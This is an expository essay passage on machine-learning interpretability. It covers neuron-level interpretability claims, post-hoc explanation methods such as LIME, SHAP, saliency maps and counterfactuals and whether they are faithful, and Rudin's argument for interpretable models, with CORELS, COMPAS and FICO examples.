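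The claim that few neurons matter at a time has had a mixed reception. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire's 92.2% leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is always on. Counting those neurons too, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active ones, not 7.8%. A more efficient ranking brings this down to 12%. The post also reports measurements on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But they have so many more neurons that the number still went up:

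| Model family | Smallest and largest size (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Individual neurons may have describable functions, as Goodfire claims, but a set of those descriptions is far from an account a person could take in. Reading 286,000 labels at one per second would take more than three days, and they would cover only one token of the reply.

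Answering a narrow enough question takes far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML, 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb. They then let the top-ranked neurons work normally, fixed the others at their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. About 200 of its more than 450,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its preferences almost perfectly.

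In a separate test, the researchers started with the 1,000 top-ranked neurons and removed the weaker connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the effect. That is a large number for a rule that children learn from examples, and a reader would have to follow those connections to see how the neurons together produce the verb.

In the same paper, Arora and colleagues used circuit tracing, which follows influences from one part of a network to the next, on 50 questions about state capitals. For the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with a substantial effect. They sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital, and then turned the groups up or down. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states, which is what one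 would expect if the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Adjusting any of five groups changed the model's top answer, but adjusting the group for the general idea of a state did not. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron from the capital group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This comes much closer to an explanation than a list of labels does, because the researchers changed the parts and saw the answer change accordingly. It is still incomplete, because the story about Dallas uses 23 of the 257 neurons and the other 234 also affected the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

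### Labelling the parts and explaining the answer

The MIT Technology Review article quoted several researchers who were unconvinced by Cammarata. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also complained it stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far. He says his findings are not a full solution and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons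 matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right, because a person could name nearly every part of a machine and still have very little idea how it works. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles that have one describable job, while Hilton's is an estimate of how much of the model's working anyone understands. There is no agreed unit for that understanding, so the 0.01% is best taken as an expert's rough judgement.

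The two-input network outputs h1 − 2·h2, where h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 responds when both are. If we change the −2 to −1, both neurons still compute what they did before, so their labels remain correct. But when both inputs are on, the output is now 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. The original network detects whether exactly one input is on, while the changed one detects whether at least one is. The neurons have the same labels in both networks, so telling the networks apart requires knowing how each one combines its neurons.

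For the same reason, a bank that had labelled every neuron in its model could tell a borrower that a neuron for missed payments was active when the model scored her application, but not yet that missed payments were why the model refused her. The neuron might have had little effect, or other neurons might have cancelled its effect. To find out, the bank would have to change the neuron's activation and see whether the decision changed, much as Arora and colleagues did with the Texas group.

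Hilton's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a model as a "mechanistic estimate" of how well it performs, which means an estimate reached by reasoning from the model's structure. Suppose a network has to pick one of ten positions in a list and is right 95% of the time. Running it on thousands of lists would measure that accuracy but not explain it. Someone who knew only that there are ten options could deduce an accuracy of 10%, which is an argument from structure, though a very poor one. A good explanation would use the weights to derive an estimate near 95%. For Hilton, full understanding also requires that the explanation leave very little of the model's success looking like a coincidence.

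The strictness of this standard is probably not the only reason people have failed to explain the 432-parameter network, since Hilton would count it as a major breakthrough even to reach the easier goal of matching the accuracy of random testing with the same amount of computation. A better objection is that the standard concerns a model's overall performance, while a borrower wants to know about one decision. The work on Dallas and Austin suggests that researchers can partly explain a particular answer without being able to derive how often the model is right. Hilton's failures therefore count against claims to understand whole models more than against every explanation of a single answer.

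An explanation should also hold for inputs that nobody used to find it. The small network's label "responds when both inputs are on", for example, fails when the first input is 2 and the second is 0, because h2 fires although the second input is off. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this problem for Goodfire's neuron descriptions. Interpretability researchers wanted, among other things, to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried, so Goodfire's choice of texts matters a great deal. The post suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model can learn only from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to get around its safeguards. It also proposes checking whether the description tells you more about what the model will do than you could have guessed from the prompt.

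Labels can be useful before they pass such tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen partly by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who found a neuron that fires on dangerous requests in English would still have to test whether it fires on the same requests in a language that was rare in training.

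## Explanations added afterwards, and whether they are faithful

A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after a black-box model has given its answer. A bank that can't follow its model's arithmetic can still lower the debt in a borrower's application, score it again and see what changes. Most post-hoc methods run experiments like this or use the model's gradients to estimate how they would turn out. They then condense the results into something short, such as a list of the features that mattered most. The list may be easy to read and still give the borrower a false idea of how the model reached its decision.

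### How the main methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Suppose a model judges whether a product review is positive. LIME makes thousands of copies of the review, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies that are closer to the original count for more, and only a few words may have a weight. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model with the lowest total of

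mismatch with the black box near this input + complexity of the simple model.

The simple model is called a local surrogate because it stands in for the black box only near one input. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for this applicant and its score for a reference, such as the average applicant. SHAP begins with the reference and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far each switch moves the score. Because this can depend on the order of the switches, SHAP averages over all orders:

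a feature's Shapley value = average of (score after switching it − score before switching it).

Twenty features can be ordered in more than 2 × 10^18 ways, so software usually estimates the average. The values always add up to the whole difference in score, which is called completeness. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only this rule has completeness and two other properties they wanted. One is that an absent feature gets zero. The other is that a feature's value doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

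Saliency maps show which pixels of an image affect a model's answer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) calculated how steeply the score for a class such as "dog" changes with each pixel. The calculation uses backpropagation, as training does, but finds slopes for the pixels instead of the weights. Pixels with steeper slopes appear brighter on the map. A later variant, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one.

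A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and is told she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. To find such a change, a computer keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input until the score reaches the target, staying as close as possible to the original input. Someone has to choose how to measure closeness. When Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicted law students' grades, the search with one measure proposed grade averages as high as 8.4. They recommend dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies, and offering several counterfactuals instead of one.

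### Faithful, plausible, or merely in agreement

An explanation is faithful to the degree it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on it.

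A faithful explanation can also look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that classified newsgroup posts as about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism group. Anyone who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have rejected this one, even though it revealed a real fault in the model.

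An explanation can agree with a model's outputs, which is often called fidelity, without giving the model's actual reasons. Suppose a bank's model uses debt, and a surrogate that uses postcodes gives the same answer for 95% of applicants because people with large debts cluster in certain areas. The surrogate has high fidelity, but it would be false to tell a borrower that the bank refused her because of her postcode.

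People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation. An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but the highlighting would not show them how the model works.

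### Two loan models with the same explanation

Two hypothetical models give each applicant a refusal score from 0 to 1. Model A gives a score of 1 only if debt is high and credit history is short. Model B adds 0.5 for high debt and 0.5 for a short credit history.

| Debt | Credit history | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 0 | 0 |
| High | Long | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low | Short | 0 | 0.5 |
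| High | Short | 1 | 1 |

An applicant has high debt and a short history, and the reference is someone with neither. In model A, if we first switch debt from the reference's value to the applicant's, the score stays at 0, and switching history then raises it to 1. In the opposite order, switching debt produces the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5. In model B, each switch adds 0.5 in either order, so both Shapley values are again 0.5.

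If the applicant pays off her debt, model A's score drops from 1 to 0 and she is accepted. Model B's score only halves, so if the bank refuses everyone who scores 0.4 or more, it will refuse her again. The explanation "debt 0.5, credit history 0.5" correctly states the Shapley values for both models, but she can't learn from it whether paying off the debt would get her the loan.

The Shapley values also depend on the reference. If we compare her with someone who has high debt and a long history, model A's value for debt becomes 0, because both people have the same debt, and its value for history becomes 1. She might conclude that her debt doesn't matter, although paying it off would still reverse the decision.

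If LIME counted all four combinations equally, it would give both models the same weights, 0.5 for debt and 0.5 for history. Its weighted sum would match model B exactly but miss each of model A's scores by 0.25. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can report how well its surrogate fits the model. A bank that passed on this figure would at least warn the applicant that the explanation left something out.

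A counterfactual distinguishes the two models better. "With low debt, you would have been accepted" is true of model A but false of model B with a cut-off of 0.4. However, it doesn't mention her credit history, so she may wrongly infer that her history didn't affect the decision.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, so an explanation that people need alongside the black box must differ from it somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If users can't know whether a given explanation is correct, they can't trust the explanation or the black box.

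Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, acknowledged that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They therefore aimed for an explanation that matches the model's behavior well near one input.

The argument works best against surrogate models that give an answer for every input, and less well against narrower explanations. The statement "With £1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it may be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the model once more. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect any approximate explanation to fail on some inputs, but they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, so that people can use it where it is faithful enough.

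This would answer Rudin only if users could tell which cases are the good ones, and an overall agreement rate doesn't help them do that. Suppose a bank refuses 10% of applicants, and the surrogate accepts everyone. It agrees with the bank's model 90% of the time but is wrong about everyone who was refused, and they are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. A local surrogate has a similar problem. It is reliable only within some region around the input, and Wachter and colleagues observe that it may be arbitrarily bad outside that region. The borrower can't tell whether a £5,000 change in her debt stays inside it.

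Rudin's "90%" also measures agreement in output, so even in the 90% of cases where the two models agree, the explanation may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS, the secret rearrest score, by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica built a linear model that imitated COMPAS and included race among its features, then claimed that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

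A linear imitation of a score can include race even when the original score ignores it. For example, a score might be high for everyone under 21 and low for everyone else. A straight line through age can't reproduce the sudden drop at 21, so it gives many of the youngest people too low a score. If one racial group has an unusually large share of people under 21, adding race to the imitation will improve the fit. A race term in the imitation is therefore not enough to establish one in the original. This example doesn't show that COMPAS is fair or that it works this way, and someone would need the COMPAS formula to settle whether it has a race term.

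Rudin objects that saliency maps leave out too much. They show which parts of an image affect the network's answer, but not what the network does with those parts. In one of Rudin's examples, a picture of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label. A reader who saw bright pixels on the dog's face would probably take them as evidence that the network had recognised a husky, and would not know that the map for the flute highlights nearly the same pixels.

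Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, and would prefer models that people can understand without them. The new name would help with ProPublica's analysis. ProPublica could say that COMPAS scores vary with race in a way that its own linear formula for age and criminal record doesn't account for, and this could be true whatever the hidden formula contains.

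### Checks on saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned about birds, so a map that explained why it recognised a bird should change a great deal.

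Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. But Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps throughout, and so did its combination with GradCAM. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative values were soon scrambled, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so a person looking at the map could easily have missed the change.

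In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what digits look like. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

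A method that fails these tests can't help a developer find out what a network has learned. Passing them is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the weights change and still be a poor explanation of how the network produced its output.

Explanations added afterwards have done better in tests where researchers know the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed wolf-or-husky classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no separate control group, so some students may have improved simply by looking at the pictures twice, but most reached the correct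 conclusion about the model.

The same paper tested LIME on simple text models that used at most ten words for each prediction. LIME found over 90% of the words the models used. This check only works on models that people can already read, and LIME may do worse on the unreadable models that people need it for.

### When the methods disagree

Methods for explaining a prediction often disagree, so a bank may not get the reassurance of seeing several give the same explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

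The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets:

- On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- On images divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
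- On individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

These disagreements don't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they may be measuring different things. Suppose a model's approval score rises by 2 points for every extra £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £5,000 less than average. The gradient for income is +2 points per £1,000, since earning more would raise her score. The Shapley value, measured against the average applicant, is −10 points, since her below-average income lowers her score. Both numbers are correct, but a report that listed income as "positive" or "negative" without saying what that meant could mislead her.

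The data scientists had no good way to resolve such conflicts. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. But explanations that agree can still all be unfaithful, as Shapley values and LIME's weights are for model A.

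### What Shapley values can't tell a borrower

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the problem with models A and B. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. For a flexible enough class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, someone who has only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about how the model would respond to a small change in one feature.

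Completeness ties the attribution to the model's behavior far from the applicant. If a model uses only income and gives an applicant an approval score of 0.6, the Shapley value for income is 0.6 minus the reference group's average score. An average of 0.4 gives a value of +0.2, and an average of 0.8 gives −0.2. Neither value shows whether her score would rise if she earned slightly more. Someone could change the model's scores for other incomes, leave them the same near hers, and get any Shapley value they wanted.

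This shows that such models exist, but training may never produce them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks. They used eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one about credit approval) and three of images, and trained ten networks on each. From the attributions, they tried to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the predictions by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images.

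SHAP was not designed to answer these questions, as its defenders can fairly point out. A Shapley value divides up the difference between a prediction and a reference, and it does that correctly. But people use Shapley values to answer these questions anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. A borrower who sees "debt: 0.5" will probably also assume that she can learn something from it about what would happen if she reduced the debt.

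*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, where complete means that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose income and savings nearly always rise together, and a bank retrains its model and gets an equally accurate one that relies on savings instead of income. A faithful ranking has to change, so it isn't stable, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The bank could decline to rank income against savings, but then the ranking is incomplete. The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for one fixed model, but it is a reason to tell borrowers which version of the model an explanation is about.

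### Testing an explanation against the model

Researchers do not agree on how to measure faithfulness, which makes it harder to establish. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three widely used measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when we remove the features the explanation names. Sufficiency is how far it falls when we keep only those features, so a small fall is good. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the changes in score that the attributions predict and the changes that actually happen.

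Model A shows how these measures can conflict. Suppose the bank gives only "high debt" as its explanation for the refusal. If we remove the high debt, the score falls from 1 to 0, the best possible result for comprehensiveness. If we keep the high debt and remove the short history, the score also falls from 1 to 0, the worst possible result for sufficiency. High debt was necessary for the refusal but not sufficient, and a borrower would want to know both facts.

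Infidelity does detect the difference between models A and B. For an applicant with high debt and a short history, Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 predict that removing either feature will lower the score by 0.5. That is right for model B but wrong by 0.5 for model A. No pair of values would work for model A, because each feature would need a value of 1 and the two would also have to add up to 1. A less demanding test is whether the attributions add up to the difference in score, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every complete method passes it automatically, so SHAP would pass it for both models.

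Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, and that people should make them according to the explanation's purpose. This seems right, provided that anyone who reports a faithfulness score also reports their choices. Otherwise a developer could pick whichever measure gave the best result.

The result of a test also depends on how it removes features. *FairFRESH* (2026), a study of food recommendations for households, reports a correlation of 0.76 between the Shapley values of a system's components and the loss when each component was removed. The paper cautions that the test removed components in the same way as the method that calculated the values, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a more independent test, in which researchers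 used SHAP to rate 116 features inside a language model, then altered the features directly and measured the effects. The correlation between SHAP's ratings of importance and the size of the effects was only about 0.26 to 0.28. The researchers found no significant relationship between SHAP's ratings and whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

Removing a feature can also create an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey patches or a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The model's output for that input may have little to do with how it treats real cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a faithful attribution as one that predicts what happens when someone changes the input in ways the model learned to handle. Many post-hoc tests use changes that the model did not learn to handle. As of November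 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

For some questions, the bank can test the model directly instead of using an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, if there is a known limit on how sharply its output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is impractical for understanding a whole model. But the bank needs only one extra run to tell a borrower whether paying off £5,000 would have changed the decision.

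She should be careful about what she infers from the answer. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment with law students, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change their race, although they came from the same network. A white student who saw only their own explanation would have had no hint that race mattered.

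## Rudin's case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, meaning those that can seriously affect a person's liberty, health, money or safety. An interpretable model is built under constraints, such as few rules or additive terms, so that people can follow its actual computation. A bank that used such a model would not need a separate method to explain it. The right constraints depend on the field. A short list of rules may suit a parole hearing, but rules about individual pixels would make little sense for an X-ray.

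The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who make or face high-stakes decisions need to check the model, correct its mistakes and combine its output with facts it leaves out.
2. Explanations added to a black box afterwards don't reliably let them do this, because such explanations can differ from what the model computes.
3. For many of these decisions, someone could build an interpretable model that is just as accurate.
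4. So nobody should use a black box for such a decision without a special justification.

COMPAS, the secret rearrest score, shows why people need to be able to check a model. If each entry had a 1% chance of error, about 73% of its 130-item forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 9% of forms with nine entries and 3% of forms with three. Mistakes still happen with short forms. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, mention that people have miscalculated a public nine-factor score in serious criminal trials, but a defendant who has the formula can redo the calculation.

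Rudin's claim about explanations has exceptions, including one of her own examples. A neural network for reading X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, "or even an explainable model", meaning a black box with an explanation added.

Most of the dispute is about accuracy. If interpretable models were much worse at predicting, a hospital might reasonably choose a black box that saved more lives, even though its doctors couldn't check it. Rudin argues that this choice rarely arises, and that people believe otherwise partly because they haven't looked hard enough for good interpretable models.

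### How to find a short list of rules

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Older methods such as CART, a 1984 algorithm for growing decision trees, add one condition at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that step. Rudin says such methods may use 200 conditions when five would give the same accuracy.

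CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), the algorithm that Angelino and colleagues developed, looks for the list with the lowest total of

training error + λ × number of rules.

The training error is the share of training examples that the list gets wrong, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point, or about 62 predictions in a training set of 6,217 people. A list with three rules and an error of 33% has a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. This is lower, and therefore better, than the total of 0.40 for a ten-rule list with an error of 30%.

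In the researchers' main experiment on rearrest, the rules could draw on about 122 conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". That allows roughly 25 billion different lists of five rules. CORELS avoids trying them all by discarding many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.36, and a certain pair of rules misclassifies 35% of the people in the training set. Adding rules after that pair can't undo those errors, because each person's prediction comes from the first rule that applies. Any list that begins with the pair must therefore have a total of at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so the program can discard every such list.

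CORELS stops when it has checked or ruled out every list, so it can prove that no other list has a lower total. The proof covers only lists made from the conditions it was given. For records from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports that the search took less than a minute. It produced a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- For a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
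- Otherwise, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, for anyone with more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- For everyone else, predict no arrest.

A defendant can work out her own prediction in seconds, and she can also see what is wrong with the list. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that "understandable models have understandable flaws". This list predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no prior offences. It also predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, which is hard to justify. A judge who saw these rules would know when to be sceptical.

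### How the rules compare with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS on 6,907 people from Broward County. They split the records into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part after training it on the other nine. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the person would be charged with a new crime within two years.

| Method | Accuracy | Error rate |
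|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 54% | 46% |

The lists in this test differed slightly from the one above, because the researchers used a λ of 0.005 and each round had different training data. Three of the ten lists had a fourth rule. The half-point advantage over COMPAS means little, since accuracy typically varied by almost two points between rounds. Random forests and several other standard methods did about equally well. Even a list that used only age and prior offences had similar accuracy.

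The comparison has two limits. CORELS learned from people in the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS from surveys and presumably didn't fit it to Broward. Reducing COMPAS's ten levels to a yes or no also discards information that a judge might use. Even so, 130 questions gave no visible advantage over three facts. The last row of the table is a reason for caution about both methods. Always predicting "no" would be right more than half the time, and the rules and COMPAS are each wrong about one person in three.

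A readable model can still be unfair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for black people than for white people. None of the best rule lists used race, even when the researchers made it available. The researchers suggest that the difference arises because the black people in these records were younger on average and had more past crimes, with an average of 4.4 against 2.6 for white people. Someone who objects to using prior offences, perhaps because police arrest some groups more readily, can see exactly where the rules use them. An algorithm can't settle whether courts should use prior offences anyway, because that is a question about justice.

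### Scorecards and additive models

Doctors have long used scoring systems, which give a patient a few whole-number points for each risk factor and add them up. Rudin describes RiskSLIM, an algorithm that chooses the points from data. Each factor can receive any whole number from −10 to 10, and the algorithm minimises prediction loss plus a penalty of λ for each factor with nonzero points. One of its scorecards predicts arrest within three years using five terms. Rudin says that instead rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers tends to give inaccurate scores.

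A generalised additive model also adds up separate contributions, but each contribution can follow a curve:

score = f1(age) + f2(debt) + f3(income) + …

A reader can plot each curve and see, for instance, that the risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off. A plain linear model could only show the risk falling by the same amount with each year of age.

Additive models have a clear limitation, because the effect of one input can't depend on another. The two-input network whose output is 1 when exactly one input is on shows what this rules out. In any additive model,

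score(1, 0) + score(0, 1) = score(0, 0) + score(1, 1),

because each side contains the same four contributions. For the network, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no additive model can match it. A rule list can do so easily: if both inputs are on, answer 0; otherwise, if either is on, answer 1; otherwise, answer 0. An analyst who tries only one kind of interpretable model may therefore conclude too soon that the problem needs a black box.

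### A credit contest and a power grid

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the contest's FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin and colleagues (2024) later reported how several kinds of model did on the data, which had 23 features:

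| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Additive model with two layers | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 73.1% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting earlier ones) | 72.3% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% |

The results varied by about two points between test sets, so the exact order isn't important, and there is no evidence here that a lender would gain accuracy by using the neural network. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72%, and an algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds. The data seem to cover applicants who were unusually likely to default, so the figures may not apply to a bank's ordinary customers.

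Rudin's interest in readable models came from an earlier project to predict manhole fires and explosions for Con Edison, New York's electricity company. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and details of cables from the 1880s. In an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin called the first attempt, which used a black box, "a disaster" because it recommended repairs that made no sense. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. When Rudin's team showed the simple models to the company's engineers, they noticed errors in the data and in the team's assumptions. Fixing these errors made the predictions considerably more accurate.

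This is a good reason to use readable models while developing a system, but a weaker reason to keep using them afterwards, since the team could have trained a black box on the corrected data. However, Rudin reports that the most accurate predictors the team found were simple models with meaningful features. Data also change after a system goes into use, and engineers who can't read the model may not notice the next error.

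### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theory of why simple models do so well begins with the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind that predict a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A model belongs to the set if

its error ≤ the lowest error of any model of that kind + θ,

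where θ (theta) is a small allowance. If the best decision tree has an error of 30% and θ is 0.01, every tree with an error of up to 31% is in the set.

Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model people can understand. To see why, suppose 1% of all models are good, and 500 simple models are scattered at random among all models. The chance that none of the 500 is good is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove a version of this and acknowledge that the assumption of random scattering is artificial.

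They also prove a theorem that doesn't need it. It has two main conditions:

- Every good complicated model must have a simple model close to it, in the sense that the two give similar outputs.
- A small change in a model's outputs must cause only a small change in its loss.

Under these conditions, if a Rashomon set is large enough to hold many separate regions of good models, each region contains at least one simple model. This result depends heavily on the first condition. A deep decision tree may have a shallow tree close to it, but for many kinds of model and data nobody can easily check whether such a simple model exists. "Simple" here means belonging to a smaller class of models, which doesn't guarantee that a judge could read one. Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing very different algorithms instead. If several do about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large,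 and it is worth searching for an interpretable model.

A large set also gives a model's users more choice. Algorithms can now list all the good simple trees, and a bank could search that list for a tree that never counts a higher income against an applicant.

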